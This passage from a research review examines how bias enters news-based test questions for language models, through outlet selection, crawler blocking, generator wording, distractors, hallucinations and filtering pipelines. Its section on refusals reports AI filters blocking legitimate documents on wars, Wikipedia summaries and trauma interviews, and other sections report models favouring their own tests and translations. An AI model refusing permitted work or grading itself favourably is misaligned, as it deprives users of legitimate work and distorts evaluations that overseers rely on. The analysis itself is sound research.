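One remedy is to delete quotations before giving the article to the generator. Haider and colleagues' system already labels every sentence as fact, opinion, borderline, quote or other. However, "quote" covers only direct quotations. If a reporter writes, without quotation marks, that the councillor described asylum seekers as parasites, the sentence may well be labelled "fact", because that label depends on a sentence's form, not its truth. Some quotations also run over several sentences, and the speaker's name may be elsewhere in the article, so Haider and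 colleagues extract quotations in a separate step. This step also records the speaker's name, occupation and affiliation where the article gives them. A test maker could use these records to check whether most of the correct answers come from one party's statements.

Zhang and colleagues' instruction to avoid quotes and opinions is simpler, and it applies as the model generates the question. But a strict ban on reported statements would exclude a lot of ordinary news. OKBench's question about Keir Starmer's defence spending, for example, is unobjectionable even though it depends on a promise.

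A narrower rule could allow questions about what a speaker promised, announced or decided, and forbid questions about how a speaker described a person, group or organisation. It would keep the Starmer question and reject the Harris question and the one about the councillor's insult. Some descriptions are important news, such as a court's finding that a company committed fraud, so the rule would need exceptions for official findings.

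## What bias remains in purely factual reporting?

News with no opinions or false statements would still have selection bias, because journalists choose which events to cover, which facts to include, and whom to quote or write about.

*Definitional Sensitivity in Media Bias Detection* (2026) names several of these choices. An outlet can emphasize the issues that suit one side (selective issue coverage), leave out a fact that readers need to judge the main claim fairly (omission), or quote one side at greater length (asymmetric source treatment). It can also add background details to steer readers' emotions.

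### Which events make the news

*Media Coverage of War Victims* (2025) compares more than 14,000 articles about Israel and Gaza that four outlets published between 7 October 2023 and 7 October 2024. The New York Times published the most and the BBC the fewest. The BBC's output jumped after some major events but not after others, while Al Jazeera English published at a high and fairly steady rate. OKBench's generator writes five questions from each article, so three articles about an attack would produce 15 questions and an unreported attack would produce none.

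News can also give whole subjects little coverage. The Global Media Monitoring Project, a network of researchers and civil society groups, has studied one day of the world's news every five years since 1995. Its latest full report, *Who Makes the News?* (2025), covers 30,049 stories from 94 countries on 6 May 2025. According to the project's *GMMP 2025 Highlights of Findings* (2025), 26% of the stories were about politics and government, 17% about the economy and 8% about science and health. Only 1.8% were about gender-based violence, compared with 16% about other crime and violence.

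If a developer wrote one item from each of 1,000 such stories, only about 18 would concern gender-based violence. If a model got half of those 18 right, its score would have a margin of error of about 23 percentage points either way, so the test would be a poor measure of how well the model handles the subject. The exact shares would differ on another day, since the biggest story on 6 May was the coming election of a new pope.

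### Which facts a report includes

Two outlets that cover the same event can still choose different facts. *You're Not Gonna Believe This* (2025) uses the term "partisan coverage filtering" for reporting the facts that favour one's own side.

*In Plain Sight* (Fan, White and colleagues, 2019) calls this kind of slant informational bias. It comes from tangential, speculative or background information that sways readers' opinions of someone in the news. The paper distinguishes it from lexical bias, which comes from word choice and which an editor can usually remove by replacing a loaded word. One of its examples of informational bias is a Fox News story about Democratic presidential candidates who demanded the release of the Mueller report on Russian interference in the 2016 election. The story adds that several candidates used petitions on the subject to collect supporters' email addresses.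 The same detail would be harmless in an article about campaign methods, but here it suggests that the candidates were exploiting the affair.

To measure both kinds of bias, Fan and colleagues chose 100 events, ten from each year between 2010 and 2019. For each event they took one article each from Fox News, the New York Times and the Huffington Post. Two annotators read the three articles side by side without knowing which outlet had published each one. They marked every passage that tended to affect a reader's feelings about one of the main people or groups, and then met to settle their disagreements.

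The annotators marked 1,727 passages in the 300 articles, and 1,249 of them (72%) were informational. The share was similar at all three outlets: 74% at the New York Times and Fox News, and 70% at the Huffington Post. Fan and colleagues suggest that journalists consciously avoid loaded language but can still introduce informational bias, on purpose or through negligence.

These counts are rough because the annotators often marked different passages before their discussions. Their agreement was 0.34 for informational bias and 0.14 for lexical bias, where 1 would mean identical markings. Their own politics sometimes affected what they marked. For example, a liberal annotator might mark it as negative bias when an article reports that a politician supports an anti-abortion law.

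Nearly half of the informational bias (48.7%) appeared in quotations. If a developer deleted every quotation and every loaded word, about 640 of the 1,727 passages would remain, or roughly two per article. Some of these are speculation, which a strict fact filter might also remove, but many are true.

A generator could easily turn such a passage into the question "What did several Democratic candidates collect through petitions for the release of the Mueller report?" The answer is correct, and the article supports it. The question contains no opinion or offensive word, but it still passes on Fox's slant. Pipelines that prompt models for very hard questions, as OKBench does, may be especially prone to this because minor details make hard questions.

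Informational bias is hard to detect automatically. Fan and colleagues trained BERT to find sentences that contain it, and the model reached 44% precision and 43% recall. Newer models probably do better, but a single article often doesn't contain enough evidence to decide. When the study's annotators couldn't agree whether a detail was relevant, they checked whether the other two outlets had reported it too.

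A test maker could use the same check. Zhang and colleagues already gather about five articles per event for LiveNewsBench, so they could accept a fact only if at least two outlets report it. This would remove many one-sided details but also exclusive stories, and it could not restore a fact that every outlet left out.

### Who appears, and in what role

In print and broadcast news, women make up 26% of the people whom audiences see, hear or read about, according to the Global Media Monitoring Project. The figure has risen nine points in 30 years, but only two of those points came in the last 15. Women's share is about 40% in North America and 19% in Asia and the Middle East. People from racial, ethnic, religious and other minorities make up about 6% of those in the news worldwide.

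Journalists also still quote women mainly as eyewitnesses or as ordinary people with an opinion, and less often as experts. Since factual questions usually ask about officials, leaders and experts, women could make up even less than 26% of the people in test questions.

Part of this gap reflects who holds power. A quiz about heads of government would contain more men than women even if reporters treated everyone alike. Whatever the cause, a model's errors about women affect its overall score less because fewer questions are about them.

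News can also cover a group often but unfavorably. Since 2007, the German journalism professor Thomas Hestermann has tracked how his country's media describe crime suspects. Logan's *German media disproportionately cover crimes where suspect is "foreign"* gives the main figures from his latest study. About a quarter of television reports on violent crime mentioned the suspect's origin, and 94.6% of those suspects were foreign or had a recent migration background. In print, a third of reports mentioned origin, and the share was 90.8%. In police statistics for 2024, the share was 34.3%.

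DW's *German media bias falsely inflates crime by foreigners* (2025) describes a sample of 168 television reports and 330 newspaper articles from January to April 2025. Logan dates the reports to 2024 but describes the same pattern.

The figures don't prove that German media cover too many crimes by foreigners. Out of 1,000 television reports, about 250 would mention the suspect's origin, and about 236 of those suspects would be foreign. If another 107 of the remaining 750 reports also concerned foreign suspects, the total of 343 would match the police figure exactly. The distortion would then come entirely from when journalists mention origin.

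There is some evidence that the choice of events matters too. DW reports that Hestermann compared two attacks from 2025, one in Munich with an Afghan suspect and one in Mannheim with a German suspect. In each, a driver killed two people. The Munich attack received twice as many mentions, and the public broadcaster ARD gave only Munich a prime-time report. This is just one pair of events, and they may have differed in other ways.

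Hestermann (2022) earlier studied the roles of immigrants in reports about migration. Stories about crimes in Germany focused on immigrants and refugees as suspects five times as often as they focused on them as victims. About a quarter of the reports covered crime and about a third covered sport, mostly star athletes. A test built from this coverage would contain few immigrants in ordinary jobs.

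News reports tend to mention a suspect's origin only when it is foreign, which could also distort the answer key. A generator can ask for a suspect's nationality only if the article gives it. If a developer generated such questions from the German television reports, about 95% of the suspects in the answer key would be foreign. A model that always assumed a foreign suspect would get about that score, so the test would reward a prejudice even though every item was true. The simplest safeguard is to forbid questions about a suspect's origin unless the story makes no sense without it.

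### Why the news favours things that happened

News reports also favour events over non-events. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* points out that an outlet will report that schools in Nevada are closing but is much less likely to report that schools in Washington are staying open. A yes-or-no question written from such a report therefore tends to have the answer "yes". Topics can disappear from the news too. After a company shuts down, few articles discuss its revenue, so a generator is unlikely to write a question about it, even though revenue would have been a sensible thing to forecast before the shutdown.

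The researchers trained DeBERTa, a weak model from 2021, on Daily Oracle's questions without giving it any articles. They tried it on four-option questions, yes-or-no questions, and questions that people had written. Half of the yes-or-no questions had "yes" as the correct answer, so a model that always answered "yes" would score 50%.

| Questions | DeBERTa's score | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Daily Oracle, yes or no | Over 80% | 50% |
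| Daily Oracle, four options | Up to 80% | 25% |
| Rebuilt version, four options | 55% | 25% |
| Metaculus | 55% | About 50% |
| Manifold | 59% | About 50% |

Metaculus and Manifold are forecasting platforms where people write the questions, most of which have yes-or-no answers. DeBERTa did only slightly better than chance on these questions. The rebuilt version used DeepSeek V3 as its generator.

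The yes-or-no result strengthens the evidence that Daily Oracle's questions contain shortcuts, because the answers are balanced and always answering "yes" would do no better than chance. DeBERTa must have used something in the wording, perhaps the unusual level of detail in questions about events that happened.

The experiment is not evidence of prejudice against any group, because the researchers did not identify the shortcut, which could be as simple as the length of the correct option. They could test for prejudice by swapping the names or nationalities in the items and checking whether DeBERTa changed its answers. If it chose the foreign suspect more often regardless of the details of the case, it would have learned a stereotype from the items.

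One partial remedy is to add a slightly altered copy of each question with the opposite answer. This balances the "yes" and "no" answers, but the researchers found that the questions are still too specific for anyone to have asked in advance.

### Which articles a program can collect

The articles a developer can obtain are already a skewed sample of the news. Many publishers bar AI companies' crawlers, the programs that download web pages, by listing them in a file called robots.txt. Following the file is voluntary, but major crawlers generally do.

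*Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2025) compared the robots.txt files of reputable news sites and misinformation sites, using ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, which assesses news sources. Among sites with such a file, 60.0% of the reputable ones barred at least one AI crawler, up from 23% in September 2023, compared with 9.1% of the misinformation sites. More than half of the reputable sites barred OpenAI's GPTBot, while no single crawler was barred by as many as 5% of the misinformation sites.

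This could noticeably change what a developer collects from the open web. If a list had 900 reputable sites and 100 misinformation sites, a crawler facing the same restrictions as GPTBot would lose more than 450 reputable sites and fewer than five misinformation sites. The misinformation share would rise from 10% to over 17%. Developers who choose their outlets by hand, as Li and colleagues did for OKBench, mostly avoid this problem.

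Blocking AI crawlers also changes the mix of well-known outlets they can collect. Press Gazette's *Eight in ten of world's biggest news websites now block AI training* describes an analysis of 11 AI crawlers and 50 leading sites. About a third of the sites blocked all 11 crawlers. Seven allowed all 11: Fox News, The Independent, GB News, Substack, the Standard, the Drudge Report and Politico. These seven differ in political leaning, but they don't represent the news as a whole.

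Chandak and colleagues ran into such restrictions when they built OpenForesight, a set of forecasting questions for training models. They used Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages, but Reuters and the Associated Press had barred even its crawler. Their roughly 248,000 articles came from Forbes, CNN, the Hindustan Times, Deutsche Welle and the Irish Times, none of which is based in Africa or Latin America. Losing the two news agencies probably matters less than it seems, since many outlets reprint agency reports, but the five outlets' editors decide which ones to reprint.

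Paywalls remove even more articles. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) tried to download 163,314 news articles about AI for *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* and obtained 26.2% of them. They obtained only 17.5% of 178,172 articles for *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025). Most of the rest were missing or behind a paywall or sign-up page, so the sample over-represents free outlets. Readers can't see this loss if a developer reports only how many articles went into a test.

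### False, corrected and AI-written reports

Real news also contains mistakes, and a mistake can become the correct answer to a test item. If an early report names the wrong man as a gunman, a generator may write a question about who the gunman was and mark the innocent man's name as correct. This is worse than using his name as a distractor, because the answer key presents the accusation as fact. A validator that compares the item with its source article would miss the error, because the two match.

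Speed makes this more likely. OKBench uses articles from the past 24 hours, when reporters may still be working from incomplete information, and a released version never changes. Waiting a week would give outlets time to correct their stories, but would make the test somewhat less current.

Later corrections can also change the answer to a factual question. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* notes that outlets update web pages without changing the publication date. For example, the energy company Enron drastically revised its 1998–2001 earnings in 2002, and many databases no longer show the original figures. The answer to a question about Enron's earnings in 2000 therefore depends on when someone looks it up. Chandak and colleagues avoid silent updates by using fixed monthly snapshots of the news. This stops later information from leaking into the forecasts, but errors that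 outlets correct after the snapshot stay in the data.

No one has measured how often corrections make test answers wrong. The nearest figure in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* is a 1–5% error rate in an earlier project that used an AI search service to determine the outcomes of forecasting questions. That rate includes the search service's own mistakes.

A validator that relies on its own knowledge may not catch false reports either. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues cite a 2025 audit in which NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, gave 11 leading models prompts based on known false claims. False information appeared in 28% of the replies. Current models may do better, but no model's training data can establish whether a report about this morning is true.

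A language model may have written some of the source articles. Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026), in *Synthetic Sources?*, put 712 real users' questions about politics, health and the environment to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They then checked the pages that the four services cited with Pangram, a program that detects AI-written text. Pangram classified about 16% of the pages as AI-generated, and the share was highest for questions about the environment.

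The 16% covers web pages of all kinds, so the share among articles from established news outlets could be very different. AI-written text can also be accurate. The main danger for a test maker is that a hallucination in the article becomes the official answer. Checking the answer with a web search only partly helps, because the search may return other AI-written pages that repeat the mistake.

### Would balancing the outlets help?

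An obvious response is to take equal numbers of articles from left-leaning and right-leaning outlets, and from every part of the world. This works best when outlets lean in opposite directions. Fan and colleagues found that the amount of negative coverage of liberals closely followed each outlet's politics. A test with equal numbers of items from Fox News and the Huffington Post should therefore be less one-sided than a test from either alone, although many of its items would still be slanted.

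Balancing does much less when outlets share a bias. In the German crime study, every suspect whose origin was mentioned in the conservative newspaper Die Welt or the left-leaning taz was foreign, so no mixture of the two would include a suspect whom a reporter had identified as German. Women are also a minority of the people in the news in every region that the Global Media Monitoring Project covers. Even in a test made entirely from North American news, where their share is highest, only about 40% of the people would be women.

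A politically balanced mix of articles can also neglect subjects that outlets on both sides rarely cover. Allaham and colleagues sorted 16,312 articles about AI's harms by the risks they mention. Environmental risks appeared in 2.4% of the articles from left-leaning outlets and 0.7% of those from right-leaning ones, so an equal mixture would have about 1.6%. Using only centrist outlets isn't neutral either, because the outlets that Media Bias/Fact Check rates as least biased reported less on nearly every kind of risk.

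Widening the range of outlets may also bring in less reliable ones. OKBench's list includes RT, which the Russian state funds. RT adds a perspective the other outlets lack, but a developer would need to check its claims with particular care.

A more direct method is to balance the items themselves. Suppose a generator produces 1,000 items, each about one person, and 260 are about women. The developer can keep all 260 and a random 260 of the items about men, which gives a balanced set of 520. Discarding the other 480 matters little because news is plentiful.

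However, a quota that only counts people can make a group's portrayal worse. If most of the immigrants in the available items are crime suspects, doubling the number of items about immigrants will roughly double the number of immigrant suspects. The quota would also have to cover roles, for example by limiting the share of each group's items that concern crime.

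## What bias does the language model add?

A fair article can still lead to a slanted test question, because the generator makes several choices of its own. It picks a fact, words the question and invents the wrong options. It sometimes adds a statement that the article doesn't support, and sometimes it declines to write anything. An invented news brief shows what these choices can change:

> On 3 March 2026, Harwick council voted 19–14 to end free bus travel for under-18s from 1 September. The scheme cost £3.2 million in 2025, and 41% of the town's under-18s used it every week. Children from low-income households will still travel free.

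### Picking the fact and wording the question

A generator could write a fair question about the vote, the date, the cost, the number of users or the exemption. But if it wrote about the cost for every story on public spending, and never about who benefits, the test as a whole would be slanted even though each question was fair.

Li and colleagues leave this choice to the model in OKBench, telling it only to find "salient facts". The choice matters more when a pipeline takes less from each article. *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?* (2026), which studies when models decide to search the web, reduces each news article to a one-sentence fact before writing a question about it. This lets the researchers tightly control what a model needs to know, but it discards the rest of the article.

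Nobody appears to have measured whether generators tend to pick facts that favor one political side. A developer could check by taking 100 articles on disputed subjects, listing the facts each side would want to cite, and counting how many from each side's list became questions.

The wording can add bias even when the fact is well chosen. Here are two questions about the Harwick brief:

- **Sound:** How much did Harwick council spend on free bus travel for under-18s in 2025?
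- **Slanted:** How much did Harwick council overspend on free bus travel for under-18s in 2025?

Both questions have the options £2.3 million, £3.2 million (correct), £4.1 million and £5.6 million. The only change is from "spend" to "overspend". The second question assumes that the council spent more than it should have, which nothing in the brief supports. A validator that only looks for £3.2 million in the brief would accept both questions. A model under test has to go along with the assumption to score the point. The wording could also favour the council, since "invest in" would suggest that the money was well spent.

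Some slanted questions contain no loaded words. *Directional Hallucinations* (Wang, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) had a model write questions about political news and told it to avoid bias and leading questions. The instructions include an example of a good question, about how a proposed carbon tax will affect the energy sector and consumer costs. The wording is neutral, but the question is about what the tax costs, not about emissions. That focus would be fine for an article about energy bills, but as a pattern for thousands of questions, it could lead the model to treat policies mainly as expenses.

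Written rules can prevent some of these problems. In *GeopoliticalQA*, Solopova, Havlytskyi and colleagues (2026) generated 5,525 questions and answers from 415 reports on subjects such as wars, sanctions and disinformation. Their rules require the generator to present claims from narrative sources as reported, not as fact. The generator must also describe what each document can and cannot answer before writing questions, because an earlier version wrote questions that didn't suit the documents, such as questions about oil prices for a guide to research methods. *GeopoliticalQA* doesn't report how often the generator broke the rule about reported claims.

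### Inventing the wrong options

The generator has the most freedom when it writes distractors, because by definition they aren't in the article. Suppose an item asks which children in Harwick will still travel free. "Children of asylum seekers" and "children of council staff" are plausible distractors of the right type, but each also suggests special treatment that nobody in the brief proposed.

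Nobody seems to have measured social bias in distractors written from news. The nearest evidence is in *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* (Proebsting and Poliak, 2025). They showed photograph captions to GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B, and for each caption asked for a new one that was definitely true, one that was possibly true and one that was definitely false. The false captions resemble distractors, since both are wrong statements about a real situation. For a caption about two women hiking in the wilderness, GPT-4's false version had them swimming in a pool, and Mistral's had them shopping for clothes.

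Proebsting and Poliak then looked for words that appeared unusually often alongside "man" or "woman" in the generated captions. GPT-4 associated women with ovens, baking and ballgowns, and men with suits, mowing and beards. When the original caption was about women, GPT-4's false captions tended to contain "suits", "meeting" and "business". GPT-4 may have treated office work as a natural opposite of what women do. A test with such wrong options would reward a model for ruling out answers that place women in business.

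An older set of captions written by paid workers contained similar gender stereotypes, so the models were not clearly worse than people in this respect. The associations with race and age were unclear, partly because the models' output rarely mentioned race.

The models did make the answers easier to guess than human writers did. Proebsting and Poliak trained BERT to guess whether a caption was true, possible or false without seeing the original. It was right 86–96% of the time on the models' captions and 72% on the human ones. GPT-4 often repeated itself, using "swimming in a pool" more than 10,000 times. All three models are from 2023, so newer ones may vary their wording more. But Daily Oracle's questions contain similar clues to their answers.

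Switching to a different language model may not reduce bias much. *Corpus Prevalence of Multiple-Choice Question Options* (2026) compares distractors from several language models and finds that they resemble one another but not human-written ones. If the models share a stereotype, distractors from three different models could all contain it.

Language models show a related bias when they invent patients for medical teaching. *Generation of Case-Based Materials Using Large Language Models in Health Professions Education*, a review of research on model-written teaching cases, reports that the cases often over-represented stereotyped groups compared with real rates of disease. Asking a model to prompt itself changed the mix of patients but didn't make it accurate. One reviewed study suggests that explicit instructions about inclusion may help. News questions mostly use real people, so the problem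 is probably limited to distractors and invented scenarios.

### Adding statements the article doesn't support

The Harwick brief doesn't say why the council ended free travel. If a model writes a question about the reason anyway, it has to supply the answer itself, and "to reduce antisocial behaviour on buses" would imply something quite different from "to balance the budget". Wang and colleagues tried to measure whether the details that models add in this way tend to favour one political side.

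Wang and colleagues used 21,727 American political news articles from 2012 to 2022, which experts had rated as left, centre or right. Llama 3 8B, a small model from Meta, wrote one question about the main point of each article. Llama and three other models then answered every question from the article alone. A detection program compared each sentence of each answer with the article and marked it as supported, unverifiable or contradictory. The researchers counted unverifiable and contradictory sentences as hallucinations. Finally, for articles rated as left or right, a classifier labelled the hallucinated sentences as left-leaning or right-leaning.

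| Model | Sentences not supported by the article | Unsupported sentences labelled left | The same, for right-leaning articles only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 7.8% | 66.9% | 61.9% |
| Llama 3 8B | 14.1% | 64.2% | 60.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 14.2% | 67.0% | 62.8% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 21.3% | 69.8% | 65.5% |
| All four | – | 67.5% | 63.2% |

Hallucinations were most common on disputed subjects such as elections, healthcare, immigration and gun control. The three open models also hallucinated somewhat more on left-leaning articles, but GPT-4o-mini did not. Wang and colleagues conclude that the models have a built-in bias toward left-leaning content, which appears when their output departs from the source.

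The hallucination rates are fairly solid, since the detector is about 90% accurate, although nobody had validated it specifically on political news. The political direction is much less certain because it depends on the classifier. On a test with equal numbers of left-leaning and right-leaning articles, the classifier recognised 77% of the left and 70% of the right, with an average F1 of 0.74. It labelled 53.4% of the articles as left, an imbalance that Wang and colleagues argue is too small to explain the figure of 67.5%.

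Wang and colleagues would be right if the classifier made the same errors on hallucinated sentences. Correcting for those errors would raise the left-leaning share to about 80%. But the classifier learned from headlines and the first couple of hundred words of articles, and Wang and colleagues applied it to single sentences. A sentence like "The bill would expand coverage" contains little evidence of political slant, and the classifier has no option for "neither". If it tends to label such sentences "left", that could produce the whole result even if the models have no slant.

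The other published figures don't settle this. They imply that the classifier labelled about 70% of the hallucinations from left-leaning articles as left, compared with 63% of those from right-leaning articles. So the labels depended only slightly on the article's leaning. We would expect this if the models add left-leaning content to everything, but also if the classifier can't detect much political leaning in a single sentence.

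A simple check would be to run the classifier on the supported sentences in the same answers. If it also labelled about two-thirds of those as left, the apparent slant would probably come from the classifier. Wang and colleagues don't report this figure.

Even if the slant is real, its effect on a test would be limited. Out of 100 sentences by GPT-4o-mini, about eight would be unsupported, and roughly five of those would lean left and three right. The four models are also small or old by the standards of late 2026, and the study covers only answers, not questions. OKBench copies its answers from the article, so its answer key is unlikely to contain many hallucinations. The risk is greater when the generator writes its answers in full sentences or adds background to the question.

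*GeopoliticalQA* gives a better idea of how often a recent generator makes such mistakes in real test items. Google's Gemma 4 wrote the answers, under instructions to use only the retrieved passages and to say when they were insufficient. GPT-5.4 graded all 5,525 items and gave about 440 of the answers (8%) the lowest mark for faithfulness to the source. Solopova and colleagues removed these from the main version of the test. They did not measure whether the errors leaned in any political direction.

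### Do newer models still lean left?

Earlier research found a clearer slant when models had more to write. In *Quantifying Generative Media Bias*, Trhlik and Stenetorp (2024) had nine models write news articles from the summaries of 2,100 real ones. Each model wrote three versions of every article: one with no political instruction, one left-wing and one right-wing. This produced 56,700 articles. Two classifiers then estimated how far each generated article was to the left or right of the original, a comparison that cancels out some of the classifiers' own bias.

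The generated articles were further left on average than the originals, even without a political instruction, and GPT-4's shifted the most. When Trhlik and Stenetorp asked for right-wing articles, most models trained to follow instructions produced articles that were only centrist. Models without that training stayed closer to the originals, which suggests that the training adds much of the slant. The slant may be smaller in test questions, because a model has to invent far less to write one question from a full article than to turn a short summary into 250 words.

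The best recent evidence suggests that language models reduce the political bias of news when they summarise it. Xia, Batorski and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias*, tested the summary features of the web browsers Google Chrome, Microsoft Edge and Perplexity Comet. They collected summaries of 13,777 articles from 15 American outlets, five each from the left, centre and right. A language model rated the political slant of every article and summary.

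About 95% of the neutral articles received neutral summaries. The summaries were less slanted than the original for 28% of the left-leaning articles and 33% of the right-leaning ones. They were less angry than the original for 56% of the articles that expressed anger, but they added fear for 12% of the articles that expressed no fear.

The summaries were no more faithful than the answers in Wang and colleagues' study. On average, the articles supported 82.8% of the sentences in a summary and contradicted 2.5%. The other 14.7% could not be verified. Most errors came from loose wording or added context, and few were outright inventions. The two studies used different detectors and tasks, so their error rates are only roughly comparable. Still, the studies suggest that a model can add unsupported details without adding much political slant.

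However, making individual articles more neutral can still shift the overall balance. Summarising neutralised 41% of the articles that favoured Republicans but only 23% of those that were hostile to them. The sample had 835 favourable and 4,203 hostile articles, or about one to five. After summarising, about 490 favourable and 3,250 hostile ones would remain, or nearly one to seven, ignoring the few neutral articles that gained a slant. Xia and colleagues suggest that this may be because the two kinds of article express their views differently. A pipeline that summarises articles before writing questions, as Daily Oracle does, could have the same effect, so its developers should compare the balance of the whole set before and after summarising.

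### Subjects that models refuse

A model that refuses to write about a subject also changes the test, and readers can't tell this from the finished questions. Suppose a developer collects 1,000 articles, 200 of them about wars, and the model refuses 30% of the war articles and 1% of the others. The developer would have questions from 140 war articles and 792 others, so the share about war would fall from 20% to 15%. The remaining war articles would probably be the milder ones.

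Solopova and colleagues met this problem with commercial AI services, whose filters often refused material on conflicts and humanitarian crises, though they don't give a refusal rate. They ran Gemma on their own hardware instead, to avoid biasing the test towards "safe" documents. When they later used GPT-5.4 to grade the 5,525 finished items, it refused none of them. For this they used OpenAI's standard service, not the more heavily filtered one that had caused the problem. Refusals can therefore depend on the service's filter as well as on the model.

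These filters can also block much less sensitive text. In *Playing log(N)-Questions over Wikipedia Abstracts* (2026), models received large numbers of Wikipedia summaries, and two of the six providers refused some of the requests. Z.ai, which makes GLM-5.3, rejected every prompt that contained 1,024 summaries. Moonshot, which makes Kimi K3, rejected most prompts of that size and some with 512. Smaller prompts got through. The error messages didn't identify the offending passage, so the researchers needed 105 requests to find what had triggered Moonshot's filter. The filter was also inconsistent, accepting one prompt twice and then rejecting it ten times in a row.

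News pipelines rarely send so much text at once, but the same thing could happen on a smaller scale. If a developer sends five articles about an event together, as in LiveNewsBench, one graphic paragraph could keep the whole event out of the test.

Refusals may also affect some groups more than others. Zhu, Stringfield and colleagues (2026) asked two small Llama models to identify themes in interviews with 21 Black men who had survived gun violence (*Can LLMs Understand the Impact of Trauma?*). They found that the models' safeguards led to "substantial narrative erasure". The interviews were long and personal, and larger models may do better. But a model that did the same when writing questions from news would leave out the people most affected by violence.

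Nobody seems to have published how often language models refuse to write questions from news articles. Developers could easily count the refusals for each subject and publish the totals with the test. They could then send the refused articles to another model or have a person write those questions.

### Tests that favour the model that wrote them

A generator can also bias the scores in its own favour. In *Silencer*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) had seven models write tests of mathematics and language understanding, then take their own and one another's tests. They divided each model's accuracy by the group's average to allow for differences in difficulty. On this scale, models scored 0.103 higher on their own mathematics tests than on a test written by people, and 0.058 higher on their own language tests. If the group's average were 60%, the mathematics advantage would be about six percentage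 points.

Yuan and colleagues traced most of this advantage to wrong answer keys. A model that puts a wrong answer in the key tends to give the same answer when it takes the test, and is marked correct. This accounted for 67% of the advantage in mathematics and 80% in language. The choice of subjects accounted for 18% and 11%, and writing style for the rest. News questions should have less of this problem because their answers come from an article, not from the model's own knowledge.

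Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, found a similar pattern in translation. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 each wrote texts, and all three translated them. When the model that wrote the texts also judged the translations, it ranked itself 0.26 to 0.55 places higher, out of three, than the other two models did. When an independent program judged instead, the advantage fell to between 0.09 and 0.24 places. Most news tests have fixed answers, so they are closer to the case with the independent program. The texts were also in languages with little training data, such as Bemba and Aymara, where each model tends to repeat its own phrases, so the effect is probably smaller in English.

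Both studies measured whether a model favours itself, but not whether it favours other models from the same company. LiveNewsBench reports that, without web access, GPT-5.2 narrowly beat Gemini 3 Pro on the benchmark's own questions, which GPT-5.1 wrote, but narrowly lost on FreshQA, which people maintain. One would expect this pattern if GPT-5.1's questions suited its successor, but differences this small could easily be due to chance in tests of this size.

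The usual remedy is to generate the questions with several models. Yuan and colleagues had the models reword one another's questions and check one another's answers, then gave more weight to the tests that agreed best with the combined result. The correlation between scores on the generated tests and scores on human-written tests rose from 0.655 to 0.833. This works because different models favour themselves in different ways. It would not remove a stereotype or political slant that all the models share.

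### When test questions become training data

Bias in test questions affects how people judge a model, but it changes the model itself only if someone trains the model on those questions. In *Understanding and Mitigating Bias Inheritance in LLM-based Data Augmentation on Downstream Tasks*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied what they call bias inheritance, in which a model trained on text that a language model wrote picks up the text's biases and may amplify them.

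In one experiment, Llama 3.1 8B wrote biographies with a deliberate gender bias. The researchers then trained the same model on a mixture of these and real biographies, with the biased ones making up between 5% and 50% of the total. The model became better at identifying men's professions and worse at identifying women's. After several rounds of this, it became worse for both.

The direction of the bias is hard to predict. In a larger version of the experiment, GPT-4o-mini recommended higher salaries for women and lower ones for men, the opposite of the gap that had widened in Llama. When its instructions didn't mention gender, Llama unexpectedly wrote more biographies of women than of men for most professions, including software engineer and professor.

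These results come from biographies and surveys, not news questions. But developers do train models on questions generated from news, such as the OpenForesight set that Chandak and colleagues built for forecasting. If the same generator writes the training and test questions, a model could learn the generator's slant in training and score higher on the test because of it. A developer can reduce this risk by having people, or at least a different model, write the test questions.

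## What do published datasets check before release?

Most checks on news-based question sets test whether the question is clear, the source article supports the answer, and only one answer is right. Three well-documented pipelines run more than 20 such checks between them, but none screens for stereotypes, offensive wording, political slant or private information.

### OpenForesight's filters

Chandak and colleagues made OpenForesight mainly to train forecasting models, but they generated their test questions the same way, with stronger models and extra checks. For the training set, DeepSeek V3 wrote three questions from each of 248,321 articles, and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick then checked the questions.

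| Stage | Questions left | Removed |
|---|---|---|
| Generation | 744,963 | – |
| Validation against the article | 295,274 | 449,689 |
| Choice of the best question per article | 157,260 | 138,014 |
| Removal of leaked answers | 150,500 | 6,760 |
| Removal of unsuitable answer types | 62,279 | 88,221 |
| Removal of early resolution dates | 52,183 | 10,096 |

At the validation stage, Llama checks each question against its source article, which OKBench's validator doesn't have. It rejects questions that are vague or in the past tense, and those with a numerical answer, a long answer or several right answers. Most importantly, the article must settle the answer beyond dispute, and most rejected questions failed this test. If several questions from an article pass, Llama keeps the one whose outcome matters to the most people.

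More than 40% of the questions chosen this way contained their own answer, although the instructions forbade it. Llama rewrote any background notes or rules for settling the question that gave the answer away, with instructions to replace the answer with a generic fake one, such as a fake name. A program then deleted the questions where the answer still appeared. If the answer is the name of someone under arrest, the rewritten notes could attribute the arrest to a fake name that belongs to a real person. The risk is probably small, but no later stage checks for it.

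Removing numerical answers also leaves a larger share of questions about people. Nearly 45% of the remaining answers are people's names, which would be more than 23,000 questions. Each of these questions identifies someone, whereas a question about the size of a fine can leave out the person who paid it.

Chandak and colleagues could measure the benefit of their filters by training the same small model on three versions of the data. Its forecasts got worse after training on 30,000 unfiltered questions, perhaps because it learned to look for leaked answers. They improved after training on 30,000 questions with the leaks removed, and improved more with only 10,000 fully filtered questions. A filter for stereotypes or private names would probably not raise a forecasting score, so developers have less reason to build one.

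The test set received more human attention. OpenAI's o4-mini-high wrote the questions, and Chandak and colleagues selected 200 from each of five outlets: Al Jazeera English, Time, The Independent, Fox News and NDTV. Grok 4.1 Fast, a model with web search, helped remove questions that it couldn't answer or whose outcome was known too early. People then read the rest and rejected any with one of four faults:

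- It has more than one right answer.
- Its outcome is still in the future.
- Its subject is too local to matter to a general audience.
- Its answer was already well known.

This left 302 questions. The test set cost about $800, or $2.65 per question, compared with about four cents for each training question.

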